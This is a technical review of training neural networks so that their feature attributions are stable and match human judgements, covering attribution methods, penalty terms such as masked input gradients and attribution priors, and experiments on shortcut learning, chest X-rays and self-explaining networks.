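# Training Models So That Their Explanations Match Human Judgements of Similarity

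## What it means for explanations to follow human similarity judgements

A neural network that classifies images or scores loan applications doesn't give reasons for its answers, but people who depend on those answers often want them. A very common kind of explanation is an attribution, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. For an image, the features are pixels, and the scores form a saliency map, usually shown as a heat map over the image.

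Most attributions come from post-hoc explainers, methods applied to a network after training. The network learned only to be accurate, so nothing in its training made its explanations behave as a person would expect. A pathologist who sees two slides that look the same, both flagged as malignant, will assume that the same patch of tissue was responsible in both. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field's mathematical definitions, points out that users carry an explanation over to any input they perceive as similar, and can make wrong decisions when it does not apply there. Since about 2017, some researchers have tried to address this by also training networks so that inputs people perceive as similar get similar explanations.

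### Four ways to compute an attribution

The simplest attribution is the input gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the model's output f changes as feature i changes and the other features stay fixed. It takes little compute, but it only reflects the model's behaviour near the current input, so it can miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit even though the output depends only on x.

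Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ (for images, usually a black picture) to the input x:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores of all features then sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the feature gets a score of 1. Computing the scores takes 20 to 300 evaluations of the network instead of one.

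LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs no access to the network's insides. It switches pieces of the input on and off, records what the model outputs each time, and fits a simple model g, normally linear with few terms, to the results. The pieces are words in a text, or "superpixels" in an image, meaning patches of adjoining, similar pixels. The fit minimises

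Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered input, z′ is its list of on and off pieces, π(z) shrinks as z gets further from the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated models. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are n features:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

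The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and f(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. φᵢ is therefore the average amount the output changes when feature i is added, over all the orders in which the features could be added. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that no other additive attribution meets three conditions: the scores sum to the model's output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. They also showed that LIME yields the same scores under one particular choice of weights. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so in practice SHAP approximates the scores.

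These methods can disagree even on a simple function. For min(x₁, x₂), with both baselines at 0 and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller value along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result is somewhat subjective. Training a network to have well-behaved attributions therefore means training it for a particular kind of attribution, and experiments have to test whether the good behaviour carries over to other kinds.

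### Three expectations

Stability, the expectation that inputs that look alike should get similar attributions, has received the most mathematical attention. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argue for it because an explanation of one input is of little use unless it stays roughly valid for nearby inputs. For example, someone who learns that income counted most in one loan decision wants to apply that explanation to an applicant who earns ten dollars more.

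People also expect attributions to fall on the features they would use themselves. A person identifies a cow by the animal, so a map that highlights the grass looks wrong. This kind of agreement is called plausibility. It is independent of stability, since a network that always relies on the grass can have stable but implausible explanations. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the quality of an explanation, such as its stability, from its content, meaning which features the model uses. Training for content requires someone who knows which features are right, whereas the paper's method trains for quality and needs no such knowledge.

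The remaining expectation is that inputs the network treats as similar should also look similar to people. A network turns each input into a representation, a list of numbers, and treats inputs as similar when their representations are close together. A system that justifies a diagnosis by showing past cases with nearby representations will convince a doctor only if the doctor also sees those cases as similar. Inputs that are close together can still have representations that are far apart. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, trained a two-layer network on a toy dataset of points in circles and moved some of the points slightly. Every moved point kept its predicted class, but some of their representations landed among those of the other class.

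### Stand-ins for human similarity

All three expectations refer to what people find similar or relevant, but most methods use a stand-in instead of asking people. Researchers typically count two inputs as similar when the numerical distance between them is below a threshold, according to *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of explanations that name a change to the input that would alter the decision. Plumb and colleagues generate neighbours by adding Gaussian noise to each feature. Others use a mirror image, since a flipped photograph of a dog shows the same dog. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires the attribution for the flipped picture to match the flipped attribution for the original.

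Some proposals define similarity partly by the model's output. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025), for example, counts two images as similar only if their pixels are close and the model's scores for the predicted class are also close. This tests the explainer more fairly, but it moves further from human judgement, because people cannot tell the model's scores from the images. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) moves closer to human judgement by measuring distance in a small set of learned concepts, such as pen strokes in a digit, because people do not read images pixel by pixel.

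For images, the stand-ins mostly count two inputs as similar only when people would too. Anyone would call a photograph and the same photograph plus invisible noise similar, so a network that explains them differently has failed by human standards as well. But the stand-ins miss nearly all the other pairs that people call similar. Two photographs of different sheep, or of the same sheep before and after it takes a step to the left, are far apart in pixels. For tables of numbers, it is doubtful that people would agree even with the pairs the stand-ins count as similar. During training, Plumb and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to features rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, and it is not obvious that people would treat two patients half a standard deviation apart in age as the same case.

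Only some projects collect human judgements. People either mark the features that matter or, for similarity, make triplet judgements, where they pick which of two items is more similar to a third.

### The training objective

Nearly all of this work shares one recipe. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a task loss, which measures wrong predictions. Explanation-guided training adds a term:

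total loss = task loss + λ × explanation penalty

The penalty grows when explanations violate the chosen expectation. For stability, it can be the squared difference between the attributions of x and those of a neighbour x′. For plausibility, it can be the amount of attribution that falls outside the region people marked. For likeness, it can be a term added for each triplet in which the network's distances disagree with the person's answer. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary training loss, so at λ = 0 the network trains as usual. When λ is very large, a network can minimise a stability penalty by outputting the same value for every input. All its gradients are then zero and its attributions never change, but the network is useless. Every stability result therefore needs to be reported with the network's accuracy.

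Training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights, so the explanation in the penalty must also be differentiable, and fast enough to recompute at every step. Input gradients meet both requirements, though they require computing second derivatives. LIME and SHAP are hard to use this way, and methods meant to improve their explanations usually penalise something simpler during training, then test the LIME or SHAP explanations afterwards.

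### How researchers measure the result

In the table E(x) stands for the attribution at x, and x′ for an input that counts as similar to x.

| Measure | What it computes | Better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stability ratio | Largest value of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all x′ near x | Lower |
| Mean squared change | Average of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖² over random x′ near x | Lower |
| Spearman correlation | 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (K(K² − 1)), where K is the number of features and dᵢ the difference between feature i's ranks in the two attributions | Higher |
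| Kendall correlation | (C − D) / (C + D), where C counts pairs of features in the same order in both attributions and D pairs in opposite order | Higher |
| Top-k overlap | Share of the k highest-scoring features that the two attributions have in common | Higher |
| Fidelity | Average of (g(x′) − f(x′))², where g is the simple local model that serves as the explanation | Lower |
| Deletion | Area under the curve of the class probability as pixels disappear, highest-scoring first | Lower |
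| Insertion | Area under the same kind of curve as pixels appear, highest-scoring first | Higher |

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola adapted the stability ratio from the Lipschitz constant, a standard bound on how fast a function can change. The ratio measures the worst case near x, so computing it requires a search. They limited the search to 200 evaluations per point, and to 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow, so the values they report may be lower than the true maximum. They also say that no single value of the ratio is the right one and that it is useful only for comparison. Mean squared change is easier to estimate, and a single unusual neighbour does not dominate it.

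The stability ratio and the mean squared change both depend on the scale of the attributions. Multiplying every score by ten raises the stability ratio tenfold, though the heat map looks the same. Similarly, a network can lower its mean squared change just by having smaller gradients. Agarwal and colleagues use percentage changes for this reason. Rank correlations and top-k overlap avoid the problem because they depend only on the order of the features. Inconsistent terms also make papers harder to compare. Subhash and colleagues complain that what one author calls robustness, another calls stability, and sometimes a third calls fidelity.

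Deletion and insertion instead measure faithfulness, meaning whether the pixels with high scores are the ones that drive the prediction. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed both tests in *RISE* because comparing a map with human-drawn boxes cannot establish faithfulness. If a network recognises cars by the road beneath them, a faithful map highlights the road and therefore scores poorly against a human-drawn box around the car. One weakness of the tests is that partly erased images look unnatural. A classifier may label an oval region on a plain background as a balloon, for example. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore start insertion from a blurred image, but for deletion they replace pixels with a constant, because a good classifier can infer the content of small blurred patches from the surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected that in tests of this type a score may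 drop simply because the network never saw such images in training. No alternative has replaced the tests. Jiao and colleagues report both, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends them for measuring faithfulness, with overlap between the map and expert-defined regions as a separate check.

"Smooth" can describe two different properties of saliency maps. A map is smooth across pixels when neighbouring pixels have similar scores, so the picture shows soft blobs. Stability is smoothness across inputs. The RISE method of Petsiuk and colleagues builds its map from enlarged, blurry masks, which makes any single map smooth across pixels whatever the network does, but the blobs may still appear in different places for the next image. The gradient of a linear model f(x) = w·x is w at every input, so it is perfectly stable, but w may vary sharply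 from one pixel to the next and look like static.

### What happens in networks trained only for accuracy

Between 2017 and 2020, several groups measured how unstable ordinary networks' explanations are. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 correctly classified photographs from the standard ImageNet collection and randomly shifted every pixel up or down by 8 intensity levels. The labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for input gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a related method. When they chose the perturbation deliberately, they could move the explanation's focus from a trailer truck to the cloud above it.

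The 30% overlap is well above chance, since two random sets of 1,000 pixels would share about 2% at the usual resolution of 224 × 224. A good deal of the map therefore survived. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise disturbed local pockets of the maps but left their overall shape largely intact. The deliberate perturbations caused the changes that a person would notice, and Integrated Gradients was the most robust to them.

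They also tested explanations by example, using a network that tells roses from sunflowers and influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affects the result on a test image. After a deliberate change to the test image that was too faint to see, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. For one sunflower, the most influential images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, even though the network became more confident that the image showed a sunflower.

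Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found the same pattern with other explainers. On a two-dimensional toy problem, LIME and SHAP gave steady attributions for a linear classifier and erratic ones for a small neural network. A nearly invisible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff moved a large network's confidence from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different saliency map. LIME and similar methods were less stable than gradients, though some of LIME's instability may come from its own random sampling rather than the model. Later, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reported that, for a network trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, small amounts of noise reduced accuracy relatively little but sharply reduced the correlation between attributions.

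Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the instability to the network, not to the explanation method. The gradients before and after the perturbation are both correct. They differ by approximately Hδ, where δ is the change in the input and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the function curves. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient is the same for every input. Networks curve a lot, and tiny changes across many thousands of pixels add up. This is the best argument for intervening in training, because if the unstable gradients are correct, the only way to make them stable and keep them correct is to change the function.

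### Why stability can be nearly free

A model with one input shows how little such a change may cost. Let

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x)

The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x) is a straight line with a fine ripple. Its slope is 1 + cos(100x), which is 2 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 0.0314. Judged by the input gradient, the feature matters a great deal at the first point and not at all at the second. The stability ratio for the pair is 2 / 0.0314, or about 64. Removing the ripple leaves f(x) = x, which has a slope of 1 everywhere. This reduces the ratio to 0 and changes no prediction by more than 0.01.

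A ripple of height A and frequency k changes predictions by at most A, but it makes the slope vary by up to 2Ak. If the ripple becomes ten times finer and ten times lower, the gradients are as erratic as before, while the effect on predictions is a tenth as large. Such ripples barely affect a task loss, so training for accuracy alone does little to remove them. A penalty on changes in the gradient penalizes them more than anything else in the function.

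Other measures give different results on this example. As a local explanation of the rippled model, the line g(x) = x has excellent fidelity, with a squared error never above 0.0001. The tangent at x = 0, which has slope 2, is off by about 0.1 at x = 0.1. The ripple barely affects Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0, because with a single feature its score is f(x) − f(0), which never changes more than twice as fast as x. So a model can be easy to explain with one method and very hard to explain with another, and the ripple is a problem only for someone who relies on the slope.

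Stability is this easy to achieve because the ripple doesn't contribute to the model's predictions. Some bends do contribute. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that splits on a feature near the value 3, so inputs at 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches and should probably have different explanations.

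## Telling a model which features should not count

A network can have stable explanations and still rely on the wrong features. Training data often allow several ways of telling the classes apart, and these can all achieve an equally low task loss, even if some will fail on new data. One remedy is to have someone who knows the task mark the features that should not count, and to penalise the network for responding to them. Earlier researchers had used human annotations this way, but only for a few kinds of classifier. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a penalty that works for any differentiable model.

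### A mask on the input gradient

Their loss has three terms:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ [Aₙᵢ × ∂(Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)/∂xₙᵢ]² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first term is the usual task loss, where yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives that class. The second term is the explanation penalty. Aₙᵢ is 1 if someone marked feature i as irrelevant for example n and 0 otherwise, so only the input gradients of marked features add to this penalty. The third term keeps the network's weights θⱼ small, as is common in training.

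The penalty shrinks the gradients of irrelevant features and does not penalize the relevant ones. Ross and colleagues considered enlarging the relevant gradients but decided against it, because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when the network is far from changing its decision, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked features, since people mark features imprecisely. Examples without a mask add nothing to the penalty.

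Suppose a model with two features and two classes gives class 1 the probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)). The gradient in the penalty for feature i is then wᵢ(1 − 2p). The weights start at w₁ = w₂ = 1, feature 2 is marked as irrelevant, λ₁ = 0.2, and the third term is ignored. For an example of class 1 with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the model gives p = 0.88, so the task loss is 0.127 and the penalty is 0.2 × (−0.76)² = 0.116. Without the penalty, a gradient step of size 1 would raise both weights to 1.12. With it, w₁ rises to 1.06 and w₂ falls to 0.82. Further steps continue in this direction, because the penalty is zero when w₂ = 0 and the model can still classify the example from feature 1 alone.

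The penalty also held back w₁, although nobody had marked its feature. The factor 1 − 2p is zero at p = 0.5, so a model can also lower the penalty by moving all its predictions toward 0.5. This is one way to explain why Ross and colleagues found that a network with too large a λ₁ does no better than guessing. λ₁ is also hard to choose because researchers normally pick such settings by accuracy on held-out data, which usually contain the same misleading feature. Ross and colleagues advise raising λ₁ until the task loss and the penalty are about equal, and they found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

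### Experiments with planted shortcuts

The simplest test used images of 5 × 5 coloured pixels. In one class, the four corners all had the same colour and the middle three pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule is enough to classify every image. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule every time. When masks marked the corners as features that should not count, it learned the other rule instead. This took masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some masked images.

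Decoy MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which each image has a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade depends on the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. When the squares were marked as features that should not count, test accuracy rose to 96%, the level the same network reaches on digits without squares.

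The third dataset combined four measurements of iris flowers with thirty of breast tumours, and each set predicted the label. An ordinary network scored 92%, but its accuracy fell to 81% when the flower features were missing from the test data. When those features were marked as ones that should not count, accuracy was almost the same with or without them. On the fourth dataset, newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, an ordinary network scored 94%, and Ross and colleagues did not try marking any features.

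The accuracy gains are large and were measured on test data where the shortcut no longer works, so they are good evidence that the networks stopped using it. But the researchers planted the shortcuts themselves and could mark them exactly, while someone working with real data has to find the shortcut first.

A variant of the method needs no annotation. It trains a network as usual, puts every feature whose gradient is at least 0.67 times the largest one into a mask, and trains a second network with that mask. It then adds the features with the largest gradients in the second network to the mask and repeats the process. An expert can inspect the resulting networks and choose among them. On the coloured images, the first two networks learned the two rules and the third did no better than chance. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored normal accuracy, although by the last repetition the network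 again relied partly on the grey squares. On the newsgroup posts, the important words changed from one network to the next, and test accuracy was unstable.

The 2017 paper concluded that once explanations stop changing, the procedure has covered all the possible models. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, softened this to "may have" and gave a counterexample. Suppose both features are positive in one class and negative in the other. Either feature is enough to separate the classes, so the procedure should find two quite different models. But the first network draws a diagonal boundary that uses both features, so the mask then covers both and the procedure finds neither model.

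### Penalising every input gradient

If the mask covers every feature, the penalty no longer expresses any view about which ones matter. It only asks that small changes to the input have small effects. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, studied a penalty of this kind, which Drucker and Le Cun had introduced in 1992:

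H(y, ŷ) + λ ‖∇ₓH(y, ŷ)‖²

Here H is the task loss and ∇ₓH is its gradient with respect to the input. Ross and Doshi-Velez mainly wanted to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. They also suspected that the noisy gradients that make a network easy to fool make its saliency maps hard to read. They criticized methods that smooth a map after training, because the network may really be sensitive to the background pixels that smoothing hides. The penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, and they chose λ so that accuracy on normal images stayed at or above 97% of its usual value.

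In a test of the idea, 11 people saw 30 pictures of digits that an attack had altered until a network misread each one as a different, chosen digit. The attack follows the network's gradients, so the altered picture suggests what the network treats as evidence for the new digit. Participants weren't shown the original labels and typed the two most plausible digits for each picture. For handwritten digits, they named the attack's target as most plausible in 16.4% of the pictures made from penalised networks and 2.0% of those made from ordinary ones. For photographs of house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%.

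A looser measure counted a network's mistake as reasonable if the participant gave the target as either answer or found no digit plausible. It rose from 26.0% to 41.8% for handwritten digits (p = 0.07) and from 63.3% to 81.5% for house numbers (p = 0.08). This is weak evidence about explanations because the p-values miss the usual threshold of 0.05, a mistake counts as reasonable even if the attack simply ruined the picture, and the participants never saw a saliency map. Ross and Doshi-Velez compared the maps by eye and thought the penalised networks' maps looked smoother and made more sense, but said they could make no quantitative claim about this.

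### Penalties on how attributions relate to each other

People often know something about how features relate, even when they can't say which pixels or genes are irrelevant. For example, neighbouring pixels should matter about equally, and so should genes that work together. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, turned such knowledge into penalties. They call any differentiable penalty on a model's attributions an "attribution prior", so the mask-based penalty of Ross and colleagues is a special case.

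They also replaced the input gradient, because it misses features wherever the output is flat. Integrated Gradients avoids this, but with a black baseline a black pixel can never get any credit, and the method is too slow to repeat at every training step. Their method, expected gradients, draws its baselines from the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

The average is over random training examples x′ and random numbers α between 0 and 1. The scores sum to the difference between the output at x and the average output over the data. During training, one random draw per example is enough because the errors average out over many steps. The method therefore adds one gradient evaluation per step.

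For images, the penalty adds up the absolute differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. This smooths each map across pixels but doesn't address stability. Erion and colleagues first divide each map by its standard deviation, so that a network can't lower the penalty just by shrinking all its attributions. On CIFAR-10, the penalised network had more than twice the accuracy of an ordinary one on very noisy images, but the penalty lowered accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%. They chose λ to allow a loss of up to 10%; when they allowed only 1%, the gain in robustness was modest. The drop on clean images is large for a gain in smoothness, and they did not ask people whether the smoother maps were more useful.

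The other two penalties improved predictions on the data they were meant for. One was used in predicting how leukaemia cells from 218 patients would respond to 145 drugs, based on the activity of the patients' genes. The penalty was Σ Wᵢⱼ(φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)², where φ̄ᵢ is the average size of gene i's attribution and Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the known link between genes i and j. Over ten training runs each, the penalised networks predicted responses in new patients significantly better than ordinary ones (p = 0.002). The penalty gave no significant improvement when the links between genes were scrambled, so the biological knowledge was probably responsible. Applying the penalty to input gradients also gave no significant improvement, which supports the switch to expected gradients. The penalised network's top genes also matched more known biological pathways, but this is less impressive, because a penalty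 that spreads credit over linked genes tends to produce such matches.

The last penalty favours models that use few features. It rewards a high Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is greatest when one feature has all the attribution. Erion and colleagues trained networks to predict ten-year survival from samples of only 100 patients, and repeated this 200 times. Networks with the penalty were sparser and more accurate than those with standard sparsity penalties or no penalty (p < 0.0001 for every comparison).

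### Small gradients on features that still matter

A mask on input gradients constrains the network only very close to each training example. In Decoy MNIST, the grey square takes ten shades in training, spaced 25 apart from 30 to 255. A network whose output is flat around each shade and changes only between them could read the digit entirely from the square, yet its gradient there would be zero on every training image. The mask penalty would also be zero, and a gradient map would wrongly suggest that the square didn't matter. The loss does not rule this out, although the network in the experiment evidently did not do it, since it kept its accuracy when the shades became random.

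Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, have a related complaint, that input gradients treat the model as fixed and ignore how it came out of its training data. They turn to influence functions, which estimate how a change to a training example would change the trained model. The full calculation needs the inverse of a huge matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. They replace that inverse with the identity matrix, which leaves a term Iₙᵢ for how strongly a change to feature i of example n would push on the weights. Their penalty is

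λ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ × Iₙᵢ × Gₙᵢ)²

where Gₙᵢ is the input gradient. Because the input gradient is still a factor, the penalty is zero whenever the gradient is, and the imagined network with the flat steps would escape this penalty as well. Whatever advantage the method has, it doesn't close that gap.

The experiments by Shao and colleagues are valuable because they directly test which part of an image a network uses, by scrambling the rest. One task was to tell horses from dogs in photographs, where many of the horse pictures had a source tag in the corner that revealed the answer. With the tag region scrambled, an ordinary network scored 71%, one trained with the mask penalty of Ross and colleagues scored 81%, and one trained with the influence penalty scored 84%. With everything except the tag region scrambled, a network that ignores the tag should do no better than chance, but the ordinary network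 scored 74%, the one with the mask penalty 65%, and the one with the influence penalty 76%. Shao and colleagues present this as a success because their network scored higher without the tag region (84%) than with only the tag region (76%), but it could apparently still get as much from the tag region as the ordinary network.

Their method did better on photographs of healthy and diseased leaves. The ordinary network scored 70% from the background alone and 50% from the leaf alone. With the influence penalty, these scores were 51% and 62%, and with the gradient mask, both were 54%.

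### Better maps without better predictions

Even if a penalty moves the attributions to the right place, the network may not generalise any better. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, initially expected better attributions to go with better generalisation. They found this in an artificial task where networks had to tell images with one cross from images with two. A marker in a bottom corner indicated the right answer in training but the wrong answer in the test. Penalties that kept attributions off the marker also improved test results.

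Chest X-rays were different. For one task, detecting an enlarged heart, Viviano and colleagues took 90% of the ill patients in the training set from one hospital's collection and 10% from another's, and reversed the proportions in the test set. For the other, detecting pneumonia, they did the same with X-rays taken from two directions. The table gives the AUC and overlap for each task. AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, so guessing would score 0.5. Overlap is the area shared by the mask and the highest-scoring pixels of the gradient map, divided by the area that either covers.

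| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pixels outside the mask shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Mask on input gradients | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

GradMask takes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores and penalises it outside the mask. ActDiff penalises the distance between the network's representations of the full image and of a copy in which the pixels outside the mask are shuffled. On pneumonia, ActDiff improved predictions the most, though its maps got slightly worse, while GradMask had the best maps but predicted at chance level. The gradient mask of Ross and colleagues barely changed the maps in either task, so its poor AUC isn't evidence about the effect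 of better maps. When the training and test sets had the same mix of patients, the methods brought little or no gain and sometimes did harm. ActDiff reduced the AUC for enlarged hearts from 0.93 to 0.63.

A likely reason is that a mask can only exclude a shortcut confined to particular parts of the image. A different hospital or camera position can change the look of the whole X-ray, including the part inside the mask. Viviano and colleagues also note that a network can learn a pattern inside the mask and then respond to the same pattern outside it. They caution that they used only medical images, and small datasets with large, artificial shifts. Still, the pneumonia results show that a network can fail to generalise even when its maps are well placed, and that a mask can help a network without improving its maps.

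### Removing regions instead of measuring slopes

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, replace gradients with a test that removes parts of the image. They divide each image into 50 regions and score a set of regions S by

F(S) = p(y | only S visible) + 1 − p(y | S removed)

where p(y | …) is the probability of the correct class. If a patch of grass alone gives the class "cow" a probability of 0.9, and the picture without the grass gives 0.2, the grass scores 1.7 out of a possible 2. A greedy search picks the regions that raise F the most, up to ten of them. The mask here marks the object, meaning what should count. If the first region picked lies outside the mask, the loss grows by that region's score. Each later region outside the mask adds whatever increase in F it brought. Context that contributes little therefore costs little, whereas a gradient mask pushes every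 marked pixel towards zero. The search is slow, so training applies the penalty only at every tenth step, and only to images that the network already classifies correctly with a probability above 0.75.

The imagined network that relies on grey squares would no longer go undetected if removing the square changed its prediction. But the method shares a weakness with deletion tests, because the network has to make predictions on images with pieces missing.

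Chen and colleagues also compared their method with controls that used the same object masks but no explanation penalty, a comparison that most earlier work lacks. One control randomly blanked out the background, and the other pasted the object onto the background of a different picture. The table gives the percent accuracy of three standard image networks on ordinary test images, averaged over three runs.

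| Dataset and network | No mask | Gradient mask | Region penalty | Better control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6 | 62.5 | 65.4 | 64.8 |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.8 | 53.6 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.2 | 55.7 | 55.9 | 56.3 |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 | 80.6 |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 76.9 |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.3 | 71.0 | 73.1 | 70.8 |

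Training with the region penalty always gave higher accuracy than training without masks, so plausible attributions did not reduce accuracy here, unlike with the smoothness penalty on CIFAR-10. But a control beat the region penalty in three of the six rows. The largest gain was nearly 15 points, for ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench. Every method that used the masks shared this gain, including the 2017 gradient mask, so it came from the masks and depended little on how training used them. The region penalty clearly beat both controls only for ViT and ResNet-101 on ImageNet-S.

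The maps also improved, though unevenly. According to RISE, an explainer not used in training, the share of Saliency-Bench images with attributions on the object rose from 40% to 46% for ResNet-101 but only from 24% to 25% for CLIP. One rival method, which suppresses activation maps outside the mask, fits the pattern in the X-rays. For ViT on ImageNet-S, it raised the share of well-placed maps from 87% to 91%, but accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that overlap with a mask does not prove that a network relies on the object.

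They also tried the penalty on an AI agent that taps buttons on Android screens, using the correct button as the mask. Successful taps rose from 84.6% to 89.2%, and the share of well-placed attributions rose from 81.5% to 86.2%. An agent trained with a reward for correct taps and no explanation penalty reached 87.7% successful taps, but its share of well-placed attributions fell to 76.9%. Each figure comes from a single training run. The percentages are all multiples of 1/65, so the test probably had 65 tasks, in which case the penalty added three successful taps.

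## Self-explaining networks with slowly changing coefficients

All the penalties so far act on attributions computed from outside the network, by differentiating it or by hiding parts of the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead built a self-explaining neural network (SENN), which computes its own attribution as part of making each prediction. Their penalty is designed to make the attributions stable, so nobody has to mark which features matter.

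### From a linear model to learned concepts

The starting point is a linear model, f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ. It is easy to explain because each coefficient θᵢ gives the size and direction of one feature's effect, and the effects simply add up. It is also too simple for many tasks, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola let the coefficients depend on the input:

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx = θ₁(x)x₁ + … + θₙ(x)xₙ

A neural network computes the coefficients θ(x), which makes the model nearly as powerful as any other deep network. Each prediction still has the form of a weighted sum, but this form alone does not explain the prediction. For example, f(x) = x₁x₂ can be written with coefficients θ(x) = (x₂, 0), which give all the credit to the first feature, or θ(x) = (0, x₁), which give it all to the second. Both reproduce f at every input, so training for accuracy provides no reason to prefer either.

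In a linear model, a coefficient also shows how the output changes when its feature changes. Here, raising x₂ from 3 to 4 raises the output from 6 to 8, although someone who saw the coefficients (3, 0) would conclude that x₂ has no effect. The output rises because the first coefficient is x₂ itself and increases with it. θ(x) therefore has to vary slowly, so that the coefficients barely change near an input and don't mislead readers in this way.

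The next step replaces raw features with a small number of concepts, such as the strokes of a digit:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Here hᵢ(x) is how strongly concept i is present, and θᵢ(x) is how much that concept counts towards a class. The explanation is the list of these pairs. An expert can supply the concepts, or the network can learn them. Setting h(x) = x makes the raw features the concepts.

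Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola learn the concepts by training h as the first half of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it from them. Penalizing reconstruction error keeps the concepts informative, and a sparsity term ensures that only a few are active for each input. They show users what a concept stands for by displaying the training images in which it is strongest.

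### Measuring change in concepts

The formal requirement is that for every input x₀ there is some number L such that, for all x close enough to x₀,

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

L may vary between inputs, since a single bound for all the data could be too strict. The right-hand side measures change in the concepts because the user reads the model as linear in the concepts. The coefficients must stay the same if a small shift in the pixels leaves the concepts unchanged, but they may change if a stroke disappears. The concepts therefore determine which inputs count as similar, so how sensible the requirement is depends on how sensible the concepts are.

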